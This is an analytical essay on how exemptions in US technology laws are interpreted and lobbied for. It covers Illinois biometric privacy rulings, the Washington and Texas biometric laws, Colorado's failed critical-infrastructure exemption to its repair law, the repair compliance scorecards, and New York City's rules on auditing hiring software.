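In *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook's users had suffered a real enough injury to sue in federal court and could sue as a class. The decision was not about photographs. Google had lost the argument about the definition, but it won its case on the injury issue eight months before the Facebook ruling. *Google Photos Defeats Privacy Lawsuit Over Face Scans* (2018), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how the judge worked to distinguish the Facebook case while reaching the opposite result.

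The Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal, and the company settled. Judge Donato refused to approve the first proposal, partly because it heavily discounted the statutory damages, and Facebook added $100 million. The Northern District of California approved the $650 million settlement in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), with at least $345 for each person who filed a claim. Facebook also agreed to turn off face recognition worldwide for every user who had not opted in, and to delete class members' face templates unless they consented to Facebook keeping them.

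The settlement is large for a privacy case but small next to what the Act allows. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, puts the number of affected users at about 1.6 million. That must be the number who claimed, since 1.6 million payments of $345 come to $552 million, most of the fund. Donato gave the claims rate as about 22%, which implies a class of roughly seven million people. At the minimum of $1,000 each, they could have sought about $7 billion, and Facebook paid about 9% of that. Facebook presumably settled because losing would have cost it far more, and the plaintiffs because a jury might have believed Facebook's expert. No appeals court decided in that case whether the photograph exclusion covers face templates.

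### Hospitals, universities and contractors

Judges have read several other exemptions much more broadly. The health care exclusion covers information "captured from a patient in a health care setting", and also information collected "for health care treatment, payment, or operations" under HIPAA. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), nurses sued over locked medicine cabinets that opened with a finger scan. They argued that the exclusion covered only patients' information, because that is what HIPAA protects. An Illinois appeals court agreed, but the state's Supreme Court did not.

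The Supreme Court read the word "or" as separating two exempt categories, one defined by whose information it is and the other by why the hospital collects it. Scanning a nurse's finger to release a patient's medicine serves treatment, so the scan is exempt. The court added that it was not exempting health care workers' biometric data in general. The court's reasoning would not exempt finger scans at the entrance to a hospital's staff car park.

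There is a good case for the nurses' reading. The usual argument about duplicated regulation doesn't apply, because HIPAA does not protect a nurse's fingerprint, and after *Mosby* the Illinois law doesn't either. The court rejected the nurses' reading because legislators used the phrase "treatment, payment, or operations", which HIPAA's rules define, without limiting it to patients.

The financial exemption applies regardless of purpose. Nothing in BIPA applies "in any manner" to a financial institution subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, or to its affiliates. In 2022 federal judges in Illinois used this clause to dismiss suits against several universities, including Northwestern and DePaul, whose students complained that online exam software had scanned their faces. The judges asked whether each university was significantly engaged in financial activities. Universities that make or administer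 student loans can meet that test, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated them as covered by the financial privacy law.

BIPA's exemption is entity-level, meaning it covers the whole institution, so it did not matter that a face scan taken during a chemistry exam had nothing to do with a loan. The judges had little room to hold otherwise. Under a data-level exemption, the university would have had to comply with BIPA for the scan and with federal law for the loan file. Illinois legislators were probably not thinking of exam software when they passed BIPA in 2008. Connecticut's legislators fixed the same problem for car dealers in 2025.

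The exemption for contractors is better drafted than the financial exemption because it depends on whom the company is working for. It covers a contractor, subcontractor or agent of a state agency or local government only "when working for" that body. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court applied it to the nonprofit company that runs Navy Pier, a Chicago tourist attraction, on behalf of a public authority. The court asked whether the company was a contractor, whether its client was a unit of government, and whether it was working for that client when it collected the data. Under the last part of this test, a security firm that guards a city office and a private warehouse would be exempt at the office and covered by the law at the warehouse.

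### Faces without names

The most important recent limit on BIPA comes from Clayton Zellmer's case, not from an exemption. Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's software turned each face into a "face signature", a string of numbers, and compared it with the templates of users who had Tag Suggestions switched on. If nothing matched, the software deleted the signature, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

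Donato ruled for Facebook in 2022 on practical grounds, holding that the Act applies only where there is "at least a minimum level of known contact" between the person and the company. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the result for a different reason. It held that data must be capable of identifying a person to count as either a biometric identifier or biometric information. Facebook's face signatures of non-users could not identify them, so the Act did not cover the signatures.

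The evidence for that finding was a declaration by Facebook's product manager, summarised in Lewis Brisbois' *2024 BIPA Developments*. According to the declaration, a signature is an abstract number that reveals nothing about a non-user and can't be reverse-engineered into a face. Donato had thought that the facts were in real dispute, but the appeals court held that they weren't. In 2018 he had left a similar argument, that the software only produces abstract numbers, for a jury to weigh.

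*Zellmer* did not reverse the earlier Facebook rulings. The Ninth Circuit's description in *Patel* helps to reconcile them, because it defined a template as a face signature that Facebook had already matched to a user's profile. The face signatures in both cases were the same kind of numbers, but Facebook had linked those in *Patel* to named accounts and had nothing to link those in *Zellmer* to. Whether the Act covers a scan therefore depends partly on what other information the company holds.

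The reading is plausible because the defined term is "identifier", and Chang had also described an identifier as something used to identify a person. But the definition of identifier lists any "scan of hand or face geometry", and the words "used to identify an individual" appear only in the definition of biometric information. Chang had refused to apply another phrase from that definition, "derived from", to identifiers, as Google wanted. The Ninth Circuit separated the two definitions less strictly.

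A harder case would be a shop whose cameras recognise a returning customer as visitor 4,182. The shop can single her out on every visit, which is surely part of what worried legislators, but it doesn't know who she is. Facebook's deleted signatures didn't raise this problem, so *Zellmer* doesn't clearly settle it. The random number in a Virginian's cookie raises much the same doubt.

*Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, noted that a federal court in California is not the leading expert on an Illinois statute, and predicted that litigation would slow a lot if other courts followed its decision. In its review of that year's cases, Perkins Coie, a law firm whose lawyers represented the technology companies' trade group in the *Patel* appeal, called *Zellmer* influential. A few days before *Zellmer*, a federal judge in Illinois had dismissed a related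 claim about the social network X, which computes a code for each uploaded picture to check it against known images of child abuse. The judge held that the plaintiff had not shown that such a code was a scan of anyone's face.

### Who gets an answer, and when

| Wording in dispute | Test | Main ruling | Years after enactment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Photographs" | Did the company measure a face, whatever the source? | Federal trial courts, from 2015 | 7 | Face templates covered |
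| Financial institutions | Is the organisation significantly engaged in financial activities? | Federal trial courts, 2022 | 14 | Universities exempt |
| Government contractors | Was the company working for a public body when it collected the data? | Illinois appeals court, 2022 | 14 | Exempt for that work |
| Health care | Did the hospital collect the data for treatment, payment or operations? | Illinois Supreme Court, 2023 | 15 | Some staff data exempt |
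| "Identifier" | Can the data identify a person? | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | 16 | Unmatched faces not covered |

Companies lost the dispute over photographs and won the other four, but that record shows little about judges' sympathies. The companies lost where they asked a judge to add a requirement that the text doesn't contain, that the scan be in person. They won the university cases because the text exempted the whole institution, however odd the result. *Zellmer* fits this pattern least well and depends most on one company's account of its own software.

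These answers took a long time even though Illinois gave millions of people a financial reason to seek them. In New York, a manufacturer's reading of "heightened safety risk" may go unchallenged for as long as the attorney general has other priorities. A private right of action doesn't guarantee that courts will read a law broadly, as the nurses and students found, but it makes a ruling much more likely. It also makes relying on a doubtful exemption riskier, because a company that guesses wrong may owe damages for every year it broke the law.

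The Illinois legislature has overruled the state's judges once. In 2023 the state Supreme Court held, in a case against the White Castle restaurant chain, that each repeated scan of the same person was a separate violation. Under that ruling, an employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days could have claimed $500,000. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method, which would reduce that claim to $1,000. The amendment also changed the Act's definitions to allow electronic signatures on releases, but it did not change the exclusions for photographs and health care or the exemptions for financial institutions and contractors.

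## Matched cases: exemptions granted and refused

On May 5, 2016, Judge Donato let the suit over Facebook's photo tagging go ahead. Three weeks later, Illinois state senator Terry Link proposed amending the state's biometric law to match Facebook's reading of it. The proposal failed within days, but Washington State passed a biometric law with a similar exclusion the following year. Comparing Illinois with Washington shows more about why requests succeed than New York's repair law does alone, because New York adopted almost everything TechNet is known to have requested. Colorado's 2026 repair bill allows a second comparison, with New York's law.

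### Illinois, 2016 and 2018

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 6074* (2016) contained three changes to the Act's scope definitions. The first excluded "physical or digital photographs", where the Act said only "photographs". The second excluded derived information from the definition of biometric identifiers, as the Act already did for biometric information. The third defined a scan as data from "an in-person process" in which "a detector or an electronic beam" passes over part of the body. Proskauer noted at the time that these changes echoed the companies' arguments in court. The second change would have removed the distinction that Judges Chang and Gottschall relied on a year later, when they held that a template made from a photo could still be an identifier.

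The amendment also described its changes as "declarative of existing law". Companies could then have argued that the Act had never covered face templates made from photos, which would have undermined the pending suits. Illinois PIRG (2016), a consumer group, objected that the amendment would remove people's protections retroactively.

EFF (2016) concluded that the Act would then have protected only fingerprints and voiceprints, because nearly all face, iris and retina systems start from a digital photograph. Fingerprints might also have lost protection, because many fingerprint readers capture an image and a company could have argued that a fingerprint template was information derived from a digital photograph.

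Link attached the amendment to an unclaimed-property bill that the House had already passed 114 to 0. He filed it on the Thursday before a holiday weekend, with the session due to end the following Tuesday. Dixon (2016), writing for the World Privacy Forum and six allies, complained that such a large change deserved proper debate. In a letter dated the day after the filing, EFF thanked Link for deciding not to move the amendment. Press accounts date the end of the effort a few days later, but they also report that the amendment never reached a vote. The Senate tabled it in November, and the bill became law without it, according to Plural Policy's *HB 6074*.

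The evidence about who asked for the amendment is secondhand. Roberts (2016), *Push to Weaken Face Recognition Law Falls Short, For Now*, quotes a lawyer at Edelson, the firm suing Facebook, who said that Facebook and Google were behind it. Facebook said it appreciated the senator's effort to "clarify the law", and Google did not comment. Biometric Update's *Facebook lobbying against facial recognition laws* cites a source in the Illinois legislature who said the push was led by CompTIA, a trade association that counts Facebook as a member. Both accounts could be true, because companies often lobby through their associations, but no draft like TechNet's redline has surfaced to show who wrote the text.

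Opponents organised quickly. Ten organisations signed EFF's letter, and the state's attorney general also raised concerns, according to Illinois Policy's *Amendment to exclude Facebook facial-recognition technology from Illinois' privacy law*. Edelson, which had brought a case under the Act's private right of action and stood to lose it, was motivated to defend the Act and ready to talk to reporters.

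A second attempt in 2018 used broader exemptions instead of redefining "scan". Biometric Update's *Illinois legislators consider amending BIPA as Facebook lobbies* describes a proposal to exempt businesses that collect biometric data for employment, human resources, fraud prevention or security. It would also have exempted any business that protected the data as well as it protected its other sensitive data. This last exemption would have turned a law about consent into a law about data security, because a company that met the security standard would no longer have needed consent. The tech council of the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, which also has Facebook as a member, supported the proposal. Facebook had given the proposal's four sponsors $5,500 in the previous six months, which is too little to explain much of their support. The proposal did not become law.

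Wyrick Robbins' *Illinois Adopts Business-Favorable Amendment to Biometric Information Privacy Act* explains that legislators did pass the 2024 limit on damages for repeated scans, after the state Supreme Court had left the matter to them. They were evidently willing to help companies with the cost of the Act, but not to exempt them from it.

### Washington's 2017 law

Representative Jeff Morris began trying to pass a biometric law in Washington State in January 2015. The version from his third year, *House Bill 1493* (2017), required a company to give clear notice and get consent before enrolling anyone's biometric data in an identification database. It did not exclude photographs.

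At the hearing on January 31, 2017, only Morris and a co-sponsor spoke in favour of the bill. Five organisations spoke against it, representing retailers, technology companies, general business, CompTIA's members, and sheriffs and police chiefs. No privacy or consumer group testified. The opponents wanted photos and video surveillance exempted and opposed a private right of action, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1493* (2017). Two weeks later the committee rewrote the bill.

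| Subject | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Before enrolling someone | Notice and consent | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Enrolments covered | Those that create identification of a person | Only those made to sell or disclose the data for unrelated marketing |
| Photographs, video and audio | No exclusion | Excluded, along with data generated from them |
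| Security uses | Outside "commercial purpose" | Also expressly free of notice and consent, with a wider definition of security |
| Enforcement | State consumer protection act, under which injured people can sue | Attorney general only |

The committee's rewrite included most of these changes but not the photograph exclusion, so legislators must have added that later. The House passed the final version by 81 to 17 and the Senate by 37 to 12, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESHB 1493* (2017).

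One change widened the law. The first draft covered only data used to confirm someone's identity when they log in to a system or account, so it might not have covered photo tagging. The enacted definition covers data used to identify a specific individual in any setting.

The definition in the Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* excludes "a physical or digital photograph, video or audio recording or data generated therefrom". The last three words have the same effect as the new definition of "scan" in Link's amendment. Read literally, they could also exclude voiceprints and irises, which the definition lists as examples of what the law protects, because software makes a voiceprint from sound and usually reads an iris from an image. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Law* (2017) said that speaker recognition might fall outside the law, depending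 on how courts read the exception.

Repealing Washington's photograph exclusion alone would achieve very little, because two other provisions also limit the law. Suppose a shop's cameras recognise returning customers so that staff can offer them discounts, and the shop keeps the data to itself. In Illinois it would need a written release from each customer. In Washington the law doesn't protect the face templates, because they are data generated from video. Without the exclusion, the shop would still have no duty to give notice, because it isn't selling the templates or disclosing them for marketing. If it used the cameras to catch shoplifters, the security exemption would also cover it.

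Morris told the Center for Public Integrity that Microsoft, Amazon and Google supported the final version but Facebook did not, Biometric Update reported. Reuters found that Amazon never took a public position, but that trade groups it funded had opposed the bill at hearings. Emails between legislators and Amazon's lobbyists show that the industry's alternative wording went into the bill, "often verbatim". Amazon's policy team then reported internally that it had negotiated "favorable changes" and that the law would have "little, if any, direct impact on Amazon's practices".

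This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of an exemption, though whoever wrote that report had an interest in presenting the result as a success. The evidence is also ambiguous, since a law can have little impact on a company either because the company is exempt or because it already complies. The first seems more likely here, because Amazon stores recordings from its Alexa voice assistant and would benefit greatly from an exclusion for audio recordings and the data made from them. But Reuters does not reproduce the emails, so it is an inference that Amazon asked for those particular words.

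Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and no case under it seems to have attracted public attention since 2017. Companies may be complying, but the statute also leaves out most face and voice data, which gives the attorney general few grounds to sue. No private suit has required a judge to decide whether the exclusion for audio also covers voiceprints.

Washington later partly restored the lost coverage. Its My Health My Data Act of 2023 defines biometric data to include face images and voice recordings from which software can extract a template, as StateScoop reported. The 2017 law remains in force, and the newer act does not protect people acting as employees, according to Quarles' *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act*.

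### Texas and the data used to train AI

Texas narrowed a biometric law that was already in force. The law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a fingerprint, voiceprint, or record of hand or face geometry for a commercial purpose. In June 2025 the governor signed House Bill 149, which added exemptions that took effect in January 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

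The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* exempts biometric data involved in developing, training, evaluating or offering AI models, unless a system is used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". A company that trains an image generator on measurements of Texans' faces is therefore exempt, while a company selling a face-search app is not. The Act doesn't specify whose use counts, so if one company trains a general model and a customer later uses it to identify strangers, it is unclear whether the developer loses its exemption too.

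A separate exemption covers AI developed or deployed to prevent fraud, harassment, security incidents or "any other illegal activity". It has no limiting condition, so it appears to cover a shop's use of face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters by name. This exemption probably matters more to the public than the one for training, because it covers systems that identify people in daily life.

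The act also contains some protections. If a company captures biometric data to train an AI system and then uses it for another, non-exempt commercial purpose, the statute's penalties and its rules on possessing and destroying the data apply. The clause does not mention the consent rule, so it is unclear whether the company must then get consent. Under another new clause, a photo's presence on the internet does not count as consent unless the person in it made it public. But that clause only explains the consent rule, from which training is exempt, so it does not protect people whose faces a developer collects solely to train a model that identifies nobody.

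The same act also has a rule for government agencies, with its own definition of biometric data. That definition copies Washington's almost word for word, including the exclusion of photographs and data generated from them. The definition for companies has no such exclusion. Texas legislators therefore knew Washington's wording and used it only for government, which suggests that they did not see it as a standard formula. The enacted text does not show who asked for either provision.

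### Colorado's "critical infrastructure" bill

Colorado's general repair law for electronics took effect in January 2026 and, unlike New York's, covers servers and networking equipment sold to businesses. By February, the legislature was already considering a bill to change that. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-090* (2026) exempted "information technology equipment that is intended for use in critical infrastructure". It used a federal statute's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States that" losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

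Opponents disagreed about how broad this definition is. iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* (2026) called it one of the broadest terms in federal policy, since the government's list of critical sectors includes communications, health care, energy, water and information technology. Bone, the former head of a data-centre repair firm that lost out under New York's law, told the House committee that the federal test is narrow. He thought the danger was that Cisco, the networking equipment maker, uses the same phrase in its marketing for any system that matters to a customer's business.

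Both criticisms make sense because of the words "intended for use in". A water utility's control network may well meet the federal test, but the router inside it is an ordinary model, which its maker presumably intends for anyone who will buy it, including water utilities. On that reading, one vital customer is enough to exempt every unit of the model, however strict the federal test is. The Denver Gazette's *Proposal exempting some IT equipment from 'right-to-repair' law fails* reports that Jake Blough, a retired repairman, told legislators that a power plant's router is the same one used at Kohl's and Barnes & Noble. A court might have rejected the manufacturers' reading, but the first version of the bill did not assign anyone to decide the question.

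An earlier bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the management of consumer protection claims by the attorney general*, was narrower and would have made manufacturers apply for the exemption. The attorney general would have considered whether the equipment was designed or primarily used for critical infrastructure, and whether releasing its parts, manuals or tools would pose a security risk. A manufacturer that filed a frivolous application could have had to pay for the review.

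#### The security argument

Cisco, TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce testified for the 2026 bill. IBM also supported it, according to KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado's landmark Right to Repair consumer protections* (2026). They argued that a repair law makes manufacturers give manuals and tools to anyone who owns the equipment, including people who want to attack it. Representative Anthony Hartsook, a House sponsor who had worked on critical infrastructure at the Pentagon, said foreign adversaries could use repair instructions to reverse-engineer the systems. The Consumer Technology Association added that networks depend on each other, so a compromised communications system could disrupt the power grid.

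Fourteen security specialists answered in Secure Repairs' *Open Letter To Colorado Senators* (2026). They cited an April 7 federal alert about Iranian attacks on American infrastructure. The attackers had scanned the internet for exposed devices with flawed software or weak passwords and had not needed repair manuals. Billy Rios, a researcher known for hacking insulin pumps, told the House committee that restricting tools could slow the people who have to respond to an attack.

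The letter shows that attackers have easier methods, but some repair tools might still help them. Danny Katz of the consumer group CoPIRG came close to conceding this in The Colorado Sun (2026). He said that if someone could hijack software meant to connect a replacement fan and use it to control the whole server, the manufacturer had designed the tool badly and owners shouldn't suffer for that. That is a fair point about blame, but the server would still be vulnerable. A better answer is that the existing law already lets manufacturers withhold tools that would disable privacy or anti-theft protections. Wayne Seltzer, who founded a repair clinic in Boulder, said in written testimony that he would reluctantly have accepted an exemption for a specific list of products.

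Supporters also said that Colorado was the only state without such an exemption. This is only loosely true of New York. Its law covers routers sold in shops, which the first version of the Colorado bill could have exempted.

#### Passage and defeat

At the Senate committee's hearing on April 2, 16 witnesses opposed the bill, six supported it and one, from Xerox, asked for a different change. Xerox said federal anti-counterfeiting rules prevented its printers from complying with the state's ban on software that blocks replacement parts, and it asked for a one-line exemption for them. The committee approved the bill 5 to 0, and the sponsors discussed narrowing the definition later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-090* (2026).

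The change came on April 16, just before the final Senate vote. Under the new text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-090* (2026), the attorney general "may adopt rules" to review exemptions. A review would have to consider whether the equipment was meant for critical infrastructure, and whether the manufacturer sold it under business or government contracts and did not normally sell it in shops. Senators adopted the amendment 35 to 0 and passed the bill 22 to 13, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026).

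The amendment looked like a safeguard, but it was much weaker than the process in the earlier bill:

- The attorney general could choose not to write any rules, and it was unclear whether equipment would then be exempt.
- Equipment counted as exempt while a review was under way, even if the manufacturer had submitted no evidence.
- Only the manufacturer could appeal, so a repair shop that disagreed with a decision had no recourse.
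- The attorney general no longer had to consider whether releasing repair materials posed a security risk, although security was the whole case for the bill.

The House committee heard the bill on April 27. This time 15 witnesses opposed it, seven supported it and four asked for changes. The opponents again included the National Federation of Independent Business, so the business lobby was divided. Representative Chad Clifford, the other House sponsor, described five possible amendments. The committee adopted one without objection, and Clifford then said he would offer no others, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-090* (2026). Members voted 7 to 4 against advancing the bill, then killed it for the session.

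Two of the amendments that Clifford left out dealt with the opponents' main complaints. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment SB090_L.012* (2026) would have deleted the presumption that equipment was exempt during a review. Its *House Committee of Reference Amendment SB090_L.010* (2026) would have replaced "intended to be used" with "used", which would probably have kept a router at Kohl's under the law. Even so, a manufacturer might have argued that a whole model "is used" in critical infrastructure if one utility has it. It isn't known whether the two changes would have won over the two more members needed for a majority.

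### Why the outcomes differed

New York's contract exemption was in one way broader than the exemption Colorado refused, because it applies whatever the product is used for. By the time Colorado's bill reached the House, a similar sales test was only one of two factors for the attorney general to consider, along with critical infrastructure. TechNet asked for both exemptions. The content of the requests therefore doesn't explain very well why New York granted one and Colorado refused the other.

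| Request | Was a law already in force? | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2016 | Yes | The Senate sponsor, who withdrew it | Dropped |
| Washington, 2017 | No | Legislature | Adopted |
| Illinois, 2018 | Yes | Legislature | Not adopted |
| New York, 2022–23 | No, passed but unsigned | Governor, then legislature | Adopted |
| Texas, 2025 (requester unknown) | Yes | Legislature, within a larger AI act | Adopted |
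| Colorado, 2026 | Yes | House committee | Refused |

Secrecy, the popular explanation, fits New York and Colorado well but not the biometric pair. TechNet negotiated privately with the governor in New York, while in Colorado its lobbyist had to testify before a panel of critics. In the biometric pair, Washington's trade groups made their requests at a public hearing and got most of them, whereas the Illinois amendment came with almost no notice and failed. The short notice may have hurt the amendment by giving opponents a second complaint, unrelated to biometrics.

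Organised opposition seems to help block exemptions, since privacy groups fought the Illinois amendment and were absent from Washington's hearing. But it clearly isn't enough on its own. Colorado's two committees heard a similar balance of witnesses, and one approved the bill unanimously while the other rejected it. New York's repair advocates were well organised and even saw TechNet's redline, but they had no vote on it.

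An explanation based on what would have happened without an agreement fits both pairs better. In Illinois and Colorado, legislators who did nothing kept a strong law. In Washington, doing nothing meant another year with no biometric law, and Morris had already gone two years without one. In New York, the sponsors risked a veto. Companies had far more to offer where sponsors needed them, or the governor, to accept a bill before any law could pass. If this explanation is right, exemptions are easiest to win while a law is being made, and afterwards they are hard to add and just as hard to remove, as Fahy found in New York.

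Texas doesn't fit because legislators there narrowed a law that was already in force. They did so in a large act that also created new rules on AI, so the exemptions may have been part of a wider bargain, but that is a guess.

Two pairs of cases can't establish why some exemptions are granted and others refused, because the cases also differ in year, subject and state politics. Illinois companies faced suits worth billions of dollars, which raised the stakes for both sides, and Colorado's repair groups could learn from New York's experience. These cases are also well known because someone leaked papers, organised a campaign or held a hearing. A request that a sponsor accepted or refused in a phone call would leave no public record, so the table probably overstates how often exemptions become public fights. The explanation based on existing laws came from these same cases, so they can't also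 be used to test it. A fair test would apply McKay's method, which counts failed requests too, to a few legislatures over several years.

Refusals may also be temporary. Illinois companies tried again two years after their first defeat, and Colorado's 2026 bill was at least the second attempt at the same exemption. Governor Jared Polis, a strong supporter of repair rights, has acknowledged that the law may need further exemptions, including one for critical infrastructure.

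## Field tests: what companies do under narrowed laws

Researchers know much less about how companies behave under these laws than about how lobbyists shaped the wording. The two best-studied examples are New York State's repair act, which TechNet's edits helped to narrow, and a New York City law on hiring software. In both cases, researchers acting as ordinary members of the public looked for a repair manual or a bias audit that the law seemed to require, and often found nothing.

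### Repair scorecards

U.S. PIRG Education Fund, which campaigns for repair laws, published its first scorecard about six months after the New York act took effect. Sherwood and Proctor (2024), in *Leaders and Laggards in New York*, graded 21 products from well-known brands that they judged the act to cover: laptops, phones, tablets, cameras, game consoles and virtual-reality headsets. They searched each maker's website for a service manual and spare parts, then asked customer service for whatever they couldn't find.

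Each product could earn 20 points. Ten depended on the manual, mainly on whether it had five features such as a list of tools and instructions for replacing parts. The other ten depended on how many parts the maker sold and whether a battery and a screen were among them. Sherwood and Proctor left out software and diagnostic tools because these varied too much between products to compare. Several of TechNet's edits weakened the duties on tools, so a phone with an A on this scorecard could still be hard for an independent shop to fix.

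Nine products earned an A or B, three a C, three a D and six an F. All four phones got an A or A-, while three of the four cameras failed. A Dell laptop with a complete manual but no parts for sale got a C, as did an Amazon tablet with plenty of parts but no manual. Even an A didn't guarantee an easy repair. An Apple representative told the researchers that only trained technicians could replace an iPhone's screen or battery, although Apple publishes the manual and sells the parts.

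The second scorecard covered 25 products in five categories, according to MASSPIRG Education Fund's *As new Right to Repair laws sweep the country* (2025). Of these, 32% earned an A, 28% a B or C, and 40% a D or F. Researchers could not get a manual for 48% of the products and found no spare parts for 44%.

Laptop grades ranged from A to D- in 2024, but every laptop surveyed in 2025 got an A or B. Apple's M3 MacBook Pro rose from a C to a B, according to Slashdot's *A Lot of Product Makers Snub Right To Repair Laws*. The improvement can't be credited to New York's act alone, because repair laws in California and Minnesota took effect between the two surveys.

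### Covered in one state, exempt in another

New York covers some products that are exempt elsewhere and exempts some that are covered elsewhere. If coverage strongly affected what manufacturers do, the grades should reflect it.

| Category | New York | Other states | Scorecard results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | Covered | Covered in California and Minnesota | All four got an A or A- in 2024 |
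| Game consoles | Covered | Exempt in California and Minnesota | In 2024, Valve's Steam Deck got an A and Sony's PlayStation 5 an F; in 2025, the Steam Deck was near the top, and MSI, Atari and Sony offered nothing |
| Dishwashers | Exempt | Covered in California and Minnesota | None got above a C in 2025 |
| Business networking equipment | Exempt if sold only by contract | Covered in Minnesota and Colorado | Not tested |

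In these tests, whether a law covered a product predicted very little about how it did. Valve and Sony had the same duties in New York but got opposite grades, and dishwashers still did badly after a year under two states' laws.

The comparison is too rough to rule out an effect from exemptions. A manufacturer usually has one website for the whole country, so if it publishes a dishwasher manual because of Minnesota's law, New Yorkers can download it too, even though their state exempts dishwashers. This means no group of products is free from the influence of state laws. The scorecards also cover only a handful of products per category. They have no grades from before the laws, so they can't show whether Valve would have sold parts anyway. They also leave out business equipment, the category where New York's contract exemption matters most.

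Sherwood and Proctor note that a bad grade doesn't prove a violation, since a manufacturer with no repair materials has none to share. The 2025 press release described the missing items less carefully, as materials "the law requires manufacturers to provide".

Two of the 2024 products show how much this matters. Meta's customer service said the company was not offering repairs for its Quest 3 headset, which got an F. If Meta supplied repair materials to nobody, it was complying with the act. (The scorecard is inconsistent on this point, because its text says Meta sold no parts and its table records a few for sale.)

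Sony's reply about its Alpha 6700 camera looks much worse, because the company said it gives repair manuals only to accredited centres and certified technicians, the practice the act was meant to end. But the camera went on sale in July 2023, the month the act took effect, and Sony had probably begun making it earlier. It is still unclear whether "manufactured for the first time" refers to the model or to each unit. If it refers to the model, the camera could be exempt by a few weeks.

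Few owners know enough about repair laws to challenge a company's compliance. In a June 2025 survey of 2,016 American adults, described in Consumer Reports' *Do You Have the Right to Repair?* (2025), 76% were unsure whether their state had a repair law. In the five states that had one, 71% were unsure.

### The Acme Revival suits

Colorado kept business equipment under its repair law, and in the summer of 2026 Acme Revival, a company that connects owners of broken electronics with technicians, sued three manufacturers under that law. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reported that no state had enforced a repair law before. The defendants are Toast, which makes payment terminals for restaurants; Owl Labs, which makes cameras for meeting rooms; and Blackmagic Design, which makes digital camera equipment.

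Acme says it has received hundreds of requests to repair Toast devices for problems including dead batteries, broken touchscreens, bad card readers and failed circuit boards. It alleges it couldn't complete some repairs because Toast failed or refused to supply what it needed. These are one side's allegations, and Acme would profit from winning.

A contract exemption like New York's would probably have excluded Toast's terminals, because restaurants normally get them directly from Toast along with the payment service. The outcome for Owl Labs is less clear. Its customers are mostly employers, but any model that retailers also stock would stay covered. Blackmagic's cameras seem the most likely to stay covered, because photography shops sell them to individual film-makers.

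New York's law took effect later and excludes circuit boards, which would also have weakened Acme's claims. Acme could not have sued under it, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

### How New York City defines a hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The law covers a tool only if it derives from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, it issues a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation, and the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about jobs. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* quotes the definition in full.

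An employer that uses a hiring tool covered by New York City's Local Law 144 must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and race group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can keep using it under Local Law 144 as long as it publishes the figure.

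"Substantially assist" could cover a lot of software. The city's enforcement agency narrowed it by rule, in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool now counts only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies solely on its output
- weights the output more than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in another way, including by a person

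The weighting test produces odd results, for example when an employer gives each candidate a total score out of 100, based partly on software, and never uses the software to overrule anyone.

| Points from each criterion | Is the tool covered? |
|---|---|
| Software 40, interview 30, experience 30 | Yes |
| Software 50, interview 50 | No |
| Software 40, interview 60 | No |
| Software 40, first interview 30, second interview 30 | Yes |

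The software has the same influence in the last two rows, and the employer has only recorded its interviews as two criteria instead of one. Two companies can also have different legal duties for the same product, because the test depends on how each one uses it. Many employers don't use points, and a manager who says the score was "one factor among several" may not know how much it mattered.

The rule does close one loophole. In its own example, an employer that uses software to screen résumés and schedule interviews needs an audit, even though people make the final choice. But many products only sort applications. If a recruiter opens the top 50 of 500 applications ranked by score, the software has in effect rejected the other 450, but the employer could still say a person made every decision.

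### What employers asked for

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published drafts for comment in September and December 2022. In *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022), it says it changed the definition of a covered tool after the first round "to ensure greater focus", and by December the text included the "rely solely" test. After the second round, the department widened a different definition. An earlier draft had covered a technique only if its designers refined it through cross-validation or with training and testing data, which are ways of checking a model on data it hasn't seen. The final rule dropped that condition and so covers more tools, according to Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*.

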